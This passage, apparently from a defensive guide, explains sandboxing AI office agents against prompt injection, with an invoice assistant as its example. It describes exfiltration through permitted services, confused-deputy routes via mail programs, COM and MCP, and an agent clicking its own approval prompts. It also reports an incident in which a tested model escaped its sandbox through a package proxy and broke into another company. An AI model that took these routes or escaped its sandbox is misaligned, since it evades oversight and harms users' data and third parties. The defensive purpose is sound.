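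Before the script starts, the child process applies the limits that can be decided in advance to itself, and the kernel enforces them. Landlock restricts access to the permitted folders and TCP ports and limits contact with other local processes. Seccomp, which filters system calls, blocks dangerous calls that Landlock doesn't cover. The child process then waits for the supervisor to be ready before it runs the script.

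The supervisor is necessary because seccomp can't check where a connection is going. A seccomp filter can read the numbers in a system call, but a request to connect gives the destination only as a pointer into the script's memory, which seccomp can't follow. Seccomp can, however, pause the call and notify the supervisor, which can follow the pointer and read the destination.

For a policy that lists names, Sandlock looks up each one when the sandbox starts and keeps the resulting addresses for as long as the script runs:

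```
policy            portal.supplier.example, TCP port 443
at the start      look up the name, keep 203.0.113.20
script connects   203.0.113.20, port 443   -> supervisor makes the connection
script connects   198.51.100.7, port 443   -> refused
```

A later change in DNS has no effect, so rebinding doesn't work. But Sandlock can't accept patterns such as `*.example.com`, because it needs specific names to look up. If the portal moves to a new address while a script is running, the script loses contact. Cloud firewalls often update the addresses instead. Google Cloud's, for example, looks names up again at intervals, which suits servers that run for months. Anna's script finishes within minutes, and each new run gets fresh addresses, so fixing them seems right for her.

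The supervisor also has to prevent a timing attack. A script can have two threads that share memory. One asks to connect to the portal, and while the supervisor checks the address, the other replaces it with an attacker's. If the supervisor then let the original call continue, the kernel would read the changed address and connect to the wrong server. Sandlock's supervisor therefore never lets the call continue. It copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses that copy to connect a duplicate of the script's socket. The script receives a connected socket, as if it had made the connection itself.

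If a policy names only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it alone. Wang and Zheng send UDP through the supervisor because the Landlock versions they worked with didn't cover it. Landlock version 10 could handle rules that depend only on UDP ports, but rules about particular servers would still need the supervisor. Version 10's checks also slow down each message a little.

Sandlock can also restrict web requests by method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to send something, and by path, the part of the address after the site's name. Anna could allow only GET requests for paths under `/invoices` at the portal. The supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy, which reads the request and applies the rule. This can work even if the script ignores proxy settings. If the request is encrypted, the proxy needs a way to read it.

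A harness can also tighten the policy during a run. Suppose the script downloads an invoice and then starts a converter to extract its text. The harness can register a function that Sandlock calls when a new program starts. To protect Anna, that function can withdraw all network access before the converter reads the file. Wang and Zheng advise against deciding whether to withdraw access based on the program's name, because malicious code can rename a program.

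Another option is to split the job into stages connected by pipes, which are one-way channels between processes. One stage downloads invoices and can't read the ledger. The next reads the invoices and updates the ledger but has no network access. White text in an invoice could still make the second stage write a wrong total, but that stage couldn't send anything to an outside server. Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and outside communication. If Anna or the vendor divides the work sensibly, no single script has all three, but the stages don't separate them inside the model's own conversation. A compromised stage can also still pass misleading data to the next one.

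Sandlock also limits memory and the number of processes, though Wang and Zheng recommend stronger kernel controls against code that deliberately exhausts the machine's resources. They assume that the kernel, the supervisor and the harness can be trusted, and they recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers. A program can apply the fixed rules to itself, but it then has no supervisor to enforce rules about particular servers.

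Sandlock's developers ran ten short tests, in which it blocked a connection to a server outside the list, allowed a connection to one on the list, and enforced the file and resource limits. All ten gave the result the policy required. The tests show that these functions work, but they don't measure how well Sandlock resists a skilled attacker.

### Reading encrypted traffic

The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can apply rules about methods and paths. It creates its own certificate authority, and the harness makes the script trust that authority. When the script connects to the portal, the proxy presents a certificate it has just made for `portal.supplier.example`. It then decrypts the request, applies the rules, and forwards the request to the real portal over a second TLS connection. Sandlock decrypts requests only if the user turns this on.

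Inspecting decrypted traffic can add a lot on a shared server. The decrypted request contains the name of the site, so the proxy can refuse a different site at the same address even if the script used ECH. The proxy can let the script fetch invoices but block it from posting to the portal's message board. It can also record what the script sent. Inspection adds much less if a destination serves a single purpose and only the supplier controls it.

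But the proxy can then read everything in those connections, including Anna's portal password and her supplier's prices. If it keeps full logs, those are confidential too and must be protected. Anyone who stole the authority's private key could impersonate any website to any program that trusts the authority. The proxy must also check the real portal's certificate itself, because the script can now check only the proxy's. Some programs will stop working because they accept only a particular certificate from their own servers.

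Most of this danger depends on which programs trust the new certificate authority. If the harness adds it to the computer's general list, Anna's browser and her online banking are also at risk. Adding it only inside the sandbox limits the risk to the script's connections. This is easier on Linux, where a harness can give the script its own certificate file, than on systems where programs use a shared certificate store.

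Maria Alice Dos Santos, who works on internet technologies at Apple, presented a macOS 26 filter that also checks the full web address and not just the site's name. It uses private information retrieval, which lets a device query a database without revealing the query to the database's operator. Apple designed the filter mainly to block listed addresses, and it works only with programs that use Apple's own web software or cooperate with the filter. It could keep an assistant's browser away from known harmful pages, but filtering a Python script with its own network code would require the proxy.

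For the invoice assistant, the better default is a proxy that checks destination names without decrypting the traffic. Anna's list has one destination, and if the portal has its own server, decryption would expose her password to another program for little benefit. She would have more reason to inspect requests to a service where anyone can open an account, because the service's name doesn't identify whose account receives the data.

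## What can still leave through a permitted destination?

Suppose Anna's accountant asks her to put the ledger on a file-sharing service instead of mailing it. Anna adds the service's name, `share.example`, to the script's list. Anyone can open an account there, including whoever wrote the white text in the invoice. The proxy would let the script upload confidential prices to that person's account, because the script connects to `share.example` on port 443 whether it uploads to that account or the accountant's.

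### One name, many accounts

Most office services use one domain name for all their customers. A mail provider's server accepts messages addressed to anyone. A document service usually identifies the account from a login or key inside the encrypted request, which a proxy that checks only names can't read. Some services give each customer a separate name, such as `annas-firm.share.example`. A rule that allows only that name is much tighter, although the service may still let Anna's account share files with others.

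Sandbox vendors warn users about this. Docker's *Policies*, a guide to its sandboxes, says that permitting a broad domain such as `github.com`, where anyone can publish code, permits access to everything other users have put there. Anthropic warns that such domains may allow exfiltration, the sending of data to someone who should not have it. Docker advises users to permit only domains "you trust with your data". That test is too weak for a shared service, because Anna can trust the company that runs `share.example` without trusting its other customers.

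InfoQ (2026) describes how a malicious file could make Cowork, an office agent, upload files from the user's workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork needs Anthropic's servers, so they were on its list of permitted destinations and the destination check allowed the upload. The upload used an ordinary function that Anthropic offers all its customers.

### Services with connections of their own

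A permitted service can also have network access that the script lacks. *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), an analysis by the software-hosting company GitLab, describes an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing a model in a sandbox with no direct internet access. The sandbox did allow access to a package proxy, a service that downloads software libraries from the internet for other programs. The agent took over the proxy through previously unknown flaws and used its connection to reach the internet. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

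GitLab concludes that if an agent can take over a service on its allowlist, it can reach everything that service can reach. People who write allowlists usually ask what data could leave through each entry, and GitLab wants them to also ask what each service can connect to.

OpenAI's model was good at finding flaws, and an invoice assistant that follows instructions hidden in white text is much less likely to break into a server. But it may not need to break in to get data out, because many office services pass data on as a normal feature. For example, a document service emails invitations to outsiders, and an office printer may be able to email scans.

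For a service that a firm runs itself, GitLab recommends blocking functions that clients never use, such as administration, and letting the service connect only to the servers it needs. It also recommends protecting any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as though it were on the open internet. Anna can take these steps for the printer. She can't restrict her mail provider's connections, so for mail she depends on the settings the provider offers, such as a switch that turns off sharing outside the firm.

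InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) adds that sensitive services should check who is making each request and what that caller is allowed to do. A server that accepts every request from the office network will also accept one from a misdirected script running there.

### What the model's provider already receives

Some destinations are on the list because the agent can't work without them. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* lists the destinations that users of GitLab's agent can't remove, including the service that runs the agent. Docker's "Balanced" policy permits AI providers by default. If the whole agent runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox's list has to include the model's servers. If the harness runs outside, the list for the script inside doesn't need to include them, but the provider still receives everything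 the model reads.

If the agent reads a bank statement by mistake, the provider receives the statement even if the sandbox blocks every later attempt to send it elsewhere. Anna may accept that, since she chose the provider and has a contract with it, but she should count it as a disclosure when she decides which folders the agent can access.

How much data reaches the model provider depends on what the tools return. If a script adds up 300 rows of the ledger and prints only the total, the provider receives the total and the script's text, and the rows stay on Anna's computer. A vendor can therefore reduce disclosure by building tools that return results instead of whole documents. This works for totals, but the model has to read an invoice itself to make sense of an unfamiliar layout.

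A model that runs on Anna's computer needs no provider. The harness can start it as a separate process, and once the model's files are on the disk, a kernel rule can deny that process all outside connections. A model small enough for an ordinary office computer will probably misread more invoices than a large hosted one. It can also follow instructions hidden in white text, and if the assistant has a tool that sends mail, it can misuse that tool just as a hosted model can.

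### Rules for requests, accounts and recipients

A proxy that can read web requests, such as Sandlock's, can permit some functions of a service and block the rest. For `share.example`, Anna could allow uploads to one folder and block the functions that create public links or invite new people. Even if a proxy blocks all uploads and allows only GET requests, an agent can still send data out in the address of a page it requests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, notes that loading an image or offering the user a link can also pass stolen information to an outsider. A GET rule therefore needs a narrow list of paths too, and it works best at a site that only the supplier controls.

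A request's method and path often don't show which account it uses. An upload to Anna's account and one to a stranger's may differ only in the key sent with the request. Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks this key. InfoQ reports that a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine now accepts only the token issued for the current session, so it refuses requests that use anyone else's. The proxy also blocks headers related to fetching by Anthropic's servers, which limits the agent's use of those servers' connections.

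Microsoft and Google let a firm's proxy add a header to requests for their business services, listing the organisations whose accounts the service may accept. Wang and Zheng are exploring a similar division of work for Sandlock, in which the local sandbox checks the method, host and path, and a separate gateway applies rules specific to each customer and rules based on what a request means.

An account rule isn't enough for mail, because a message from Anna's own account can go to anyone. If the assistant sends through a web interface, the host, method, path and key are the same for every recipient, so the proxy has to read the message and check each address in it, including those that receive copies. Anthropic lets users customise the proxy in Claude Code's sandbox to enforce arbitrary rules on outgoing traffic, so they could add this check, but someone has to write it and keep it working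 when the mail service changes.

A simpler design is a small program outside the sandbox that accepts a text from the script and mails it to the accountant, so the script never supplies an address. Some mail services can also restrict who an account can send to. If Anna gives the assistant its own mail account, that restriction applies even when a connector sends the message from the vendor's servers, where her computer can't block it.

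### Credentials that the script never holds

Anna's supplier protects its portal with a key, a long secret string that the script has to include in each request. If the script holds the key, white text can make it reveal the key along with everything else, and whoever receives it can log in from another computer as long as the key is valid.

Help Net Security's *Nono* describes a free sandbox for coding agents that keeps such keys out of the script's reach. Each tool call gets a stand-in for the real key, called a phantom credential. Nono also limits the call to the files and network destinations it needs, and these permissions expire when the call ends. Luke Hinds, who co-founded the company behind Nono, built it on Landlock for Linux and Seatbelt for macOS, so on Windows it runs only inside the Linux subsystem.

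The stand-in can't open the portal, so a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real key. With the portal set up as a service called `portal`, a request goes through these steps:

```
system keychain      holds the real portal key
script               holds a stand-in
script -> proxy      http://127.0.0.1:8100/portal/invoices
                     with the stand-in
proxy -> portal      https://portal.supplier.example/invoices
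                     with the real key
portal -> script     the list of invoices, through the proxy
```

The address 127.0.0.1 always means the computer itself, so the script's request never leaves Anna's machine in that form. The kernel still lets the script connect only to the proxy. According to nono's source file *credential.rs*, the proxy loads the keys when it starts and can insert them into a header or the web address.

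Nono also has a mode that works like the proxy in the previous section, but it can't add a key in that mode because it can't read the encrypted request. When Nono's proxy adds a key, it receives the request unencrypted from a process on the same computer and encrypts it only for the trip to the portal. The script therefore doesn't need to trust an extra certificate authority, but it has to send its requests to the proxy's address instead of the portal's. For programs that can't change the address, Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that intercepts outgoing requests and overwrites the login header with the real key.

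Many office websites don't issue keys for programs and expect a person to fill in a login page. After login, the site normally gives the browser a cookie, a piece of text that identifies the logged-in user. Anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account. The methods listed in Nono's source file don't include filling in a login page, so the proxy would need extra work to handle such a site and keep its cookie out of the sandbox.

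A substitute credential protects the key, but the script can still use the key through the proxy. White text could make the script download every price list the portal holds for Anna's firm and copy the contents into the next message to any permitted recipient. Overwriting the login header, as Docker does, also protects the data a little. If the script tries to upload a file to a stranger's account with the stranger's key, the proxy replaces that key with Anna's, so the file can't reach the stranger's account that way. This works only if the script has no other route to the same service that lets the stranger's key through.

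The other remedy is to limit what the real key can do. InfoQ recommends credentials that cover only one task and expire soon. If the supplier can issue a key that reads invoices and nothing else, the portal itself will reject a request for the price lists.

| Remedy | Does it protect the credential? | Does it protect the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on method and path | No | Partly, by closing functions that the task doesn't need |
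| Only Anna's own account | No | Against uploads to other accounts, but not against sharing from hers |
| Fixed recipients | No | Yes, as long as the permitted recipients are trustworthy |
| Substitute credential | Yes | No, unless the proxy also blocks or replaces all other credentials |
| Short-lived key for one task | Partly, because a stolen copy soon expires | Partly, because the key opens less |

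For the invoice assistant, a fixed recipient probably prevents the most harm, because the task ends with a message to one known person. The proxy should also hold the portal key, but that isn't a reason for Anna to let the script contact more places.

### The lethal trifecta

If an agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta" (private data, untrusted content and a way to send), an attacker only needs to put malicious instructions where the model will read them. The invoice assistant has the ledger, the supplier's invoices and a way to mail the accountant. A mail tool alone can supply all three parts, because it can read private messages, receive messages from strangers and send replies.

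Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found leaks of this kind between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Blocking that route is a sensible first step because people often want an assistant for its access to private data, and models can't reliably ignore instructions in what they read. Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of injections, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through.

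But a vendor can close a route only in its own product. Users who combine tools from several vendors can recreate the trifecta even if each tool is safe alone, and Willison advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether. If Anna's assistant can read invoices and the ledger but has no network tool, installing a calendar connector may let it send data out through invitations to outside guests.

GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* uses the trifecta to rate the company's own agents. According to this rating, a sandbox, a narrow scope and limited tools keep agents that run as isolated jobs on a server from having all three parts. GitLab's other agents have all three unless someone strictly restricts their tools, and without that restriction, security depends mainly on human approval. These agents work on software projects, but the same holds for an office assistant that runs with Anna's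 rights and asks before each message.

### The invoice task in two stages

Anna can split the invoice task, as Sandlock's pipelines do, so that no single process has all three parts. One process reads the invoices and can't send anything. The other sends a fixed form and can't read her files:

```
reader    read Invoices; read and write Ledger
          no network
          output: one record for each invoice

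record    supplier    one of the 40 names on Anna's list
          number      12 letters or digits
          amount      0.01 to 50,000.00
          due date    a day within the next year

sender    no access to Invoices, Ledger or Bank
          checks every field, fills in Anna's template
          mails the result to the accountant only
```

The kernel enforces the limits on both processes, but the harness also has to separate the model's tools. If a model reads invoices and then writes mail in the same conversation, it reconnects the two stages. The reading stage gets its own conversation, with no tools for sending anything. If the model is hosted, the harness still sends the invoice text to the provider, so only the reader's scripts are cut off from the network. The sender doesn't need a model, because a short ordinary program can check four fields and fill in a template.

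Wang and Zheng relate their stages to the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model reads untrusted text without access to important tools, and another has the tools but never sees the text. Wang and Zheng point out that such designs assume something enforces this separation. Kernel limits on each stage can enforce it even if a model misbehaves.

White text can still falsify the record, and the sender would mail any wrong amount within the permitted range. If the record had a free text field and the second stage used a model, an injected instruction in that field could mislead that model too. Sandlock does not control what passes through the pipe between its stages. InfoQ reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, uses the term "trust handoff" for cases where an agent stays inside its limits but something outside them acts on its output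 with greater rights. The pipeline deliberately makes such a handoff to the sender, so the sender has to treat each record as possibly hostile.

A valid record can also hide private data, but the form limits how much. A choice among 40 supplier names can hold log₂ 40, or about 5 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twelve letters or digits can hold 62 bits, a choice among five million amounts can hold 22, and a choice among 365 dates can hold between 8 and 9. Each record can therefore hold about 98 bits, enough in principle for a bank account number. A page of 2,000 letters and digits would need more than a hundred records without compression.

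The invoice number accounts for well over half of the record's capacity, so if the accountant can do without it, removing it cuts the capacity to about 36 bits. The harness can also limit the number of records sent to the number of files in Invoices. Any data that still leaks goes to the accountant, so a thief would need access to the accountant's mail or a way to get the message forwarded. These limits are probably safe enough for a small firm.

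The fixed form makes the assistant less useful. It can't tell the accountant that a supplier seems to have charged twice for one delivery, because the record has no place for a remark. Anna could add a field with a few standard remarks, such as "possible duplicate". This would add only a few bits, but she would have to think of the remarks in advance.

Wang and Zheng leave it to the stage designer to find a workable division, and they acknowledge that a legitimate step often needs all three parts at once. If an invoice contains only "see the portal for details", the reader needs a page from the network. A separate stage could fetch the page, but if the reader chooses the address, the address can carry data out. The harness would have to limit the choice to invoice numbers already on Anna's list.

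Correspondence is harder to divide. Suppose a supplier writes to ask why Anna hasn't paid, and the assistant has to check the bank statements and answer. The reply depends on a stranger's message and on private data, and goes back to the stranger in free text. A list of permitted recipients doesn't help, because the person who could have planted an instruction in the message is also the proper recipient. Anna could limit replies to a fixed form, either "paid on" with a date or "not yet paid", which may be enough for a routine query but not for a dispute. For a dispute, she can give the assistant only the statement it needs and no sending tool, have it draft a reply, and send the reply herself after reading it.

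## What if the agent works through the screen or other applications?

The folder and network rules stop the invoice script from opening Anna's Bank folder and let it connect only to the supplier's portal. They don't restrict her mail program. If instructions in white text get the script to use the mail program to attach `march.pdf` and send it to a stranger, the kernel applies the mail program's permissions and allows it.

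This gap matters more for an office assistant than for a coding agent, which can do most of its work with files and commands. An agent that does bookkeeping may have to click through an accounting program that can't be operated any other way.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a folder called SYSX, so the operators had given it the right to write there. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them chose BILL:

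```
user's rights        may not write SYSX/BILL
compiler's rights    may write anything in SYSX
user's request       put the debugging output in SYSX/BILL
compiler opens       SYSX/BILL   -> allowed
result               the billing records are gone
```

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights causes it to misuse its own. The compiler had the right to write to SYSX for its statistics and to the user's files for the user's output, but the request contained only a file name and did not indicate whose rights applied.

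The invoice assistant is itself a deputy, because the person who wrote the white text has no rights on Anna's computer and must use the assistant's. A sandbox reduces the rights that person can use through the assistant. The mail program is a second deputy, which the assistant can act through, and it still has all of Anna's rights.

Hardy's remedy was to have the caller hand over access to the file instead of its name. The user would then have had to open BILL first, and the system would have refused. Linux's portal for composing email works this way. A sandboxed application passes the portal open handles for the attachments, so the application can attach only files it could already open. Most other ways of controlling a mail program accept a path, which the mail program opens with its own rights.

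### Control through the screen, mouse and keyboard

Some agents take a screenshot, let the model choose a point on it, and simulate a mouse click there. Others use the accessibility interface, which operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. This interface lets a program list, read and operate the buttons, menus and text fields in other programs' windows.

Windows doesn't ask Anna for permission before a program copies the screen or sends input to another program's window. It does block a process from sending input to a window whose process has a higher integrity level. But her mail program and an ordinary assistant both run at the medium level, so this check doesn't stop the assistant from sending input to the mail program. Running the script at the low level would keep it from controlling her normal windows, but then it couldn't operate the accounting program either.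 The check also doesn't prevent screen capture. Any ordinary process on Anna's desktop can usually copy the screen, except for windows that their applications have excluded from capture.

macOS does ask. An application needs the Accessibility permission to control other programs' windows and a separate permission to record the screen. Anna grants Accessibility to the assistant as a whole, so an assistant that may click in the accounting program may also click in Mail and on her bank's website. Screen recording is similarly broad, although recent versions of macOS also have a picker with which she can share a single window.

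On Linux, what an agent can do through the screen depends on the display server. Any program connected to an X11 server can normally watch the screen and simulate keystrokes. Under Wayland, a program usually has to go through a portal, where the user approves the request and chooses which screen or window the program may see. The user can also approve simulated input there, but that approval isn't limited to one application. Even under Wayland, an unsandboxed program can often bypass the portal and press buttons in other windows through the accessibility service.

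An agent that controls the mouse can also answer some of the prompts meant to restrain it. Windows normally shows administrator prompts on a separate desktop that ordinary programs can't reach, and macOS ignores simulated clicks on many of its permission prompts. But the harness's own "Allow this action?" box is an ordinary window, and if the agent can click in it, it can approve its own actions without Anna.

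### Direct requests to other programs

Programs can also send each other commands without going through a window. On Windows, many do so through the Component Object Model (COM), and the classic version of Outlook offers most of its functions this way:

```
ask Windows for the object Outlook.Application
create a message to stranger@mail.example
attach C:\Users\Anna\Bank\march.pdf
send
```

COM permissions determine which accounts may start or call a program, but not which of its functions they may use. Outlook can warn the user when another program tries to send mail, but by default it does so only if the computer's antivirus software is missing or out of date. Running the script in an AppContainer helps because most COM programs don't accept calls from one. A separate account also helps because Windows would normally start a new copy of Outlook under InvoiceAgent, with no mailbox and no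 access to Bank.

The Mac equivalent is the Apple event, a message that tells another application to do something. macOS requires the user's consent for each pair of applications, such as the assistant and Mail. This permission is narrower than Accessibility, but it covers every command that Mail accepts, including reading old messages and sending new ones. Finder can reach files that macOS otherwise protects, so an assistant with permission to control Finder can have it copy those files somewhere the assistant can read. Applications in Apple's App Sandbox can be given finer permissions, such as composing a message in Mail without access to existing mail. This works only when the application being controlled has sorted its commands into groups that can be permitted separately.

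Linux desktops use D-Bus, a service that passes messages between programs. A process can usually call anything on its user's bus, and on many distributions that includes the manager that starts background programs. A confined script that reaches the bus could use this manager to run a command. The new process would be a child of the manager rather than the script, so it would inherit none of the sandbox's limits. Flatpak filters the bus so that only calls to listed services get through. The bubblewrap sandbox from the invoice example is stricter because its file tree doesn't contain the socket for the bus.

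Assistants increasingly get their tools from separate programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to a harness. A local MCP server is an ordinary process. If it runs with Anna's rights and offers a tool that mails any file at a given path, the agent can use it to send any file Anna can read, just as it could through Outlook. Windows keeps a registry of MCP servers. It runs servers reached through the registry in a separate session, under a separate agent account, with access only to approved resources by default. A harness that starts its own servers without the registry doesn't get this protection.

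| Channel | Check | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated input on Windows | Integrity levels | Control of any window at the same level or lower |
| Accessibility on macOS | Consent for each controlling application | Control of almost all windows |
| Screen and input under X11 | Access to the display server | Nearly everything on the desktop |
| Screen and input under Wayland | Consent through a portal | The chosen screen or window; input to any application |
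| COM | Permissions for accounts | All functions that the target offers |
| Apple events | Consent for each pair of applications | Usually every command the target accepts |
| D-Bus | Access to the bus, sometimes with a filter | Without a filter, almost every service on it |
| Local MCP server | The harness's approval, and the server's own account or sandbox | Whatever the server's tools can do |

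Anna wants a rule like "enter bills in the accounting program, but don't touch the payment settings", and none of these checks can express it. In practice, she can either close a channel or trust the agent with most of what the channel gives access to.

### From Agent Workspace to Microsoft Execution Containers

In 2025, Microsoft previewed Agent Workspace, which runs agents that need application windows, such as Copilot Actions, in a separate session under a separate account. A session is a logged-in environment with its own desktop and input devices, like the one each person gets when two people are logged in to the same PC. Anna could keep working on her desktop while the agent used a separate one.

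File access was the weak part, because agents could get into six of the user's personal folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. The invoice task needs far less. If Anna kept Bank inside Documents, the separate account would no longer protect it.

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), generally available since October 2026, generalised the idea. Agent Workspace was one fixed arrangement, whereas MXC lets a developer choose the kind of isolation and write the access rules for each job. There are four types of container:

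- A process container runs a command on the user's own desktop with restricted rights. It starts quickly and suits short scripts. According to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, it relies on AppContainer mechanisms on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux.
- A session container, available only on Windows, has its own account, desktop and clipboard, and suits long jobs or work in application windows.
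- A Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) container runs Linux tools on a Windows machine.
- A micro-VM is a small virtual machine for riskier code. This type is still experimental.

The session container is the one that addresses the confused-deputy problem. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that separate sessions reduce the risk of fake windows, injected input and data leaking between sessions. The agent can't click on Anna's mail program because that program's windows are on another desktop. It can start a mail program in its own session, but that program runs under the agent's account and has no extra rights for the agent to misuse, so it can't open Bank either.

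An agent that works through the screen needs a session in which it can interact with applications. Microsoft's first release, in June, supported only non-interactive sessions, so an agent couldn't click through an accounting program, for example. By October, Clubic was describing session containers in which agents can interact with applications. These need a somewhat newer build of Windows 11 than process containers do, so a firm may be able to run process containers but not session containers.

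### One policy file for different systems

All four types take their rules from a file in JSON, a common text format for settings. Microsoft's project page, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, divides the policy into files, network and user interface. In plain words, Anna's might read:

```
container    session
files        read Invoices; read and write Ledger
network      portal.supplier.example only, through a proxy
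interface    own desktop, own clipboard
```

The developer writes the policy outside the agent, and the agent can't change it. But the same line in the policy may be enforced differently on different operating systems. On a Mac, for example, the list of host names still needs a proxy. The personal notes also titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* attribute these differences to the usual difficulty of putting a common layer over different technologies, and say macOS currently enforces the least.

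The list of files is hard to get right because a program may need a font or settings file that its developer never thought of. According to Clubic, MXC has three modes that help. Enforcement mode blocks operations the policy doesn't permit. Learning mode also blocks them, but records each refusal in a report. Permissive mode allows them and records them. Only process containers on Windows produce these reports, so Anna's session container wouldn't produce one.

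Permissive mode provides no protection, so a developer should use it only with harmless test invoices. The same goes for a related audit function, which records what a trusted program touches and drafts a policy from it. According to the notes, this function turns the sandbox off for that run. A person also needs to review any policy drafted this way, because if the test invoice contained instructions in white text and the model followed them, the draft would list the Bank folder as something the task requires.

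### Which of an agent's tools stay outside?

MXC protects only the work an application passes to it. An assistant whose vendor hasn't adopted MXC still runs on Windows 11 with the user's full rights. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw supported MXC at the October release, and Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity were due to follow.

Even an application that uses a sandbox may leave many of its tools outside it. The best-documented case is GitHub Copilot, the coding agent of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the manual for the code editor VS Code, explains that in Copilot sessions the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, and can also cover MCP servers that the session starts. The agent's built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files don't run as separate processes, so they stay outside the sandbox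 and use the editor's own permission system. Microsoft adds that this sandbox is neither a virtual machine nor a separate user account, and advises against relying on it alone as a security boundary.

For Anna, a similar design would stop a script from opening `march.pdf`, but the assistant's file tool might still open it if the vendor made a mistake in its permission code. Office assistants do a larger share of their work through built-in tools than coding agents, which do much of theirs in the shell, so a sandbox that covers only the shell covers less of an office assistant's work.

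The command-line version of Copilot can also run some commands outside its sandbox. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* says that "most of the commands and tools" run inside it. When the sandbox blocks a command, Copilot can ask the user to approve a second attempt with broader access, and this option is on by default. On some Windows machines, the approved retry first relaxes only the file and process limits and keeps the network limits, but if that fails too, the same approval can let the command run without any sandbox. The command then also receives the real passwords and keys that the sandbox had replaced with placeholders.

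GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* describes network settings that also apply to Copilot's built-in web requests and its connections to remote MCP servers. This check is weaker because those operations happen inside the agent's own process, so the agent's software has to enforce the settings on itself. Local MCP servers run inside the sandbox by default, so the agent can't use a mail tool to get around the sandbox unless the user turns that setting off.

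A vendor could avoid most of this by putting the whole assistant, including its built-in tools, into a session container. The file tool would then run under the agent's account, and a bug in its path check would expose only what that account can read. The harness would still need a connection to the model and somewhere to keep its settings where the agent can't rewrite them.

### A session, a cloud computer or a check in the browser

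A separate session still shares the kernel on Anna's PC and her office network. Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft describes as generally available, moves the agent to a virtual PC in Microsoft's data centre. If white text takes control of the agent there, the damage stays within a machine that the firm can throw away and that doesn't have Bank on it. Microsoft also plans to bring MXC to these machines, so the same kind of rules would apply to an agent there as on a local PC.

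The drawback is that everything the task needs has to be available on the cloud PC. Anna would have to upload the invoices and the ledger, or connect the cloud PC to the folder service where she keeps them, and connecting the whole service could also give the agent access to the Bank folder. The agent couldn't use an accounting program installed on her own computer. The product is aimed at companies that manage many agents centrally, so a session container is probably a better fit for a firm of Anna's size.

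Neither arrangement can distinguish between the agent's actions on a website. Suppose the accounting program is a website. Viewing a bill and changing the bank account that customers pay into both send encrypted requests from the same browser to the same server, so they look alike to the kernel. But the browser has each request in readable form before encrypting it.

Meng and colleagues (2025) use this in *ceLLMate*, a browser extension that restricts agents on websites. Rules about clicks would be fragile, because a button can move or change its label and several buttons can have the same effect. ceLLMate instead uses what they call an agent sitemap, which translates low-level browser behaviour into actions that a person would recognise. For the accounting site, part of one might look like this:

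```
GET   /bills/...               view a bill
POST  /bills                   enter a bill
POST  /settings/bank-account   change the account customers pay into

policy for this task           allow: view a bill, enter a bill
```

The website's owner writes the basic policies. A model then selects those that fit the user's request and fills them in, because no developer could list a general-purpose browsing agent's permissions in advance. If the agent later follows an instruction in white text to change the bank account, the extension refuses the request, whichever button the agent clicked. Meng and colleagues report that such policies blocked several kinds of prompt injection and added little delay.

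This comes closer to the rule Anna wants than any operating-system permission does. But it requires website owners to describe their sites, and so far they have little reason to. The model that picks the policy can also misread the request and allow too much. The extension governs only the browser it is installed in, so an agent can escape it by starting a different browser or switching the extension off. The kernel can prevent that, so it makes sense to use both. The session container confines the agent to one browser, and the extension controls what the agent may do there.

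| | Can the agent open Anna's local files? | Can it click in her programs? | Can the control tell apart two actions on one website? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session container | Only those the policy grants | No | No |
| Cloud computer | Only copies that reach it | No | No |
| ceLLMate | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, if someone has described the site |

### Accounts the session is logged in to

A new session isn't logged in to any accounts. Its browser has no cookies and its mail program has no mailbox, so the agent can do little harm and little work with them. To make the agent useful, Anna logs the session in to her mail, the accounting site and perhaps her bank. Those services then give the agent the same access as Anna. It can read ten years of her mail from its own desktop as easily as from hers, and any payment it makes through her bank is as valid as one she makes herself.

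Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that access to a permitted service often lets the agent change things there as well as read them. Restoring files on Anna's computer won't undo those changes.

The limit has to come from the account itself. Many accounting services let a firm add a user who can enter bills but can't change payment details, and many business banks offer a login that can view statements but not pay. Anna can give the agent those logins and its own mailbox for suppliers' invoices. If her bank doesn't offer a view-only login, she should keep the agent logged out of the bank, download the one statement the agent needs and put it in a folder the agent can read.

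## What can kernel-level monitoring see, and can it stop an action in time?

For the dispute with her supplier, Anna put a bank statement in a folder the assistant can read. The assistant can also send mail. Both permissions are reasonable, but she doesn't want the statement sent out. A rule that applies to each action separately can't block mail only when the assistant has already read the statement. To do that, the system has to record what the assistant has done and check that record before the next action.

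The kernel is a good place to monitor an agent, because a script has to go through the kernel to open a file or make a connection. However, many monitoring tools can only record these actions, not block them.

### Recording and blocking

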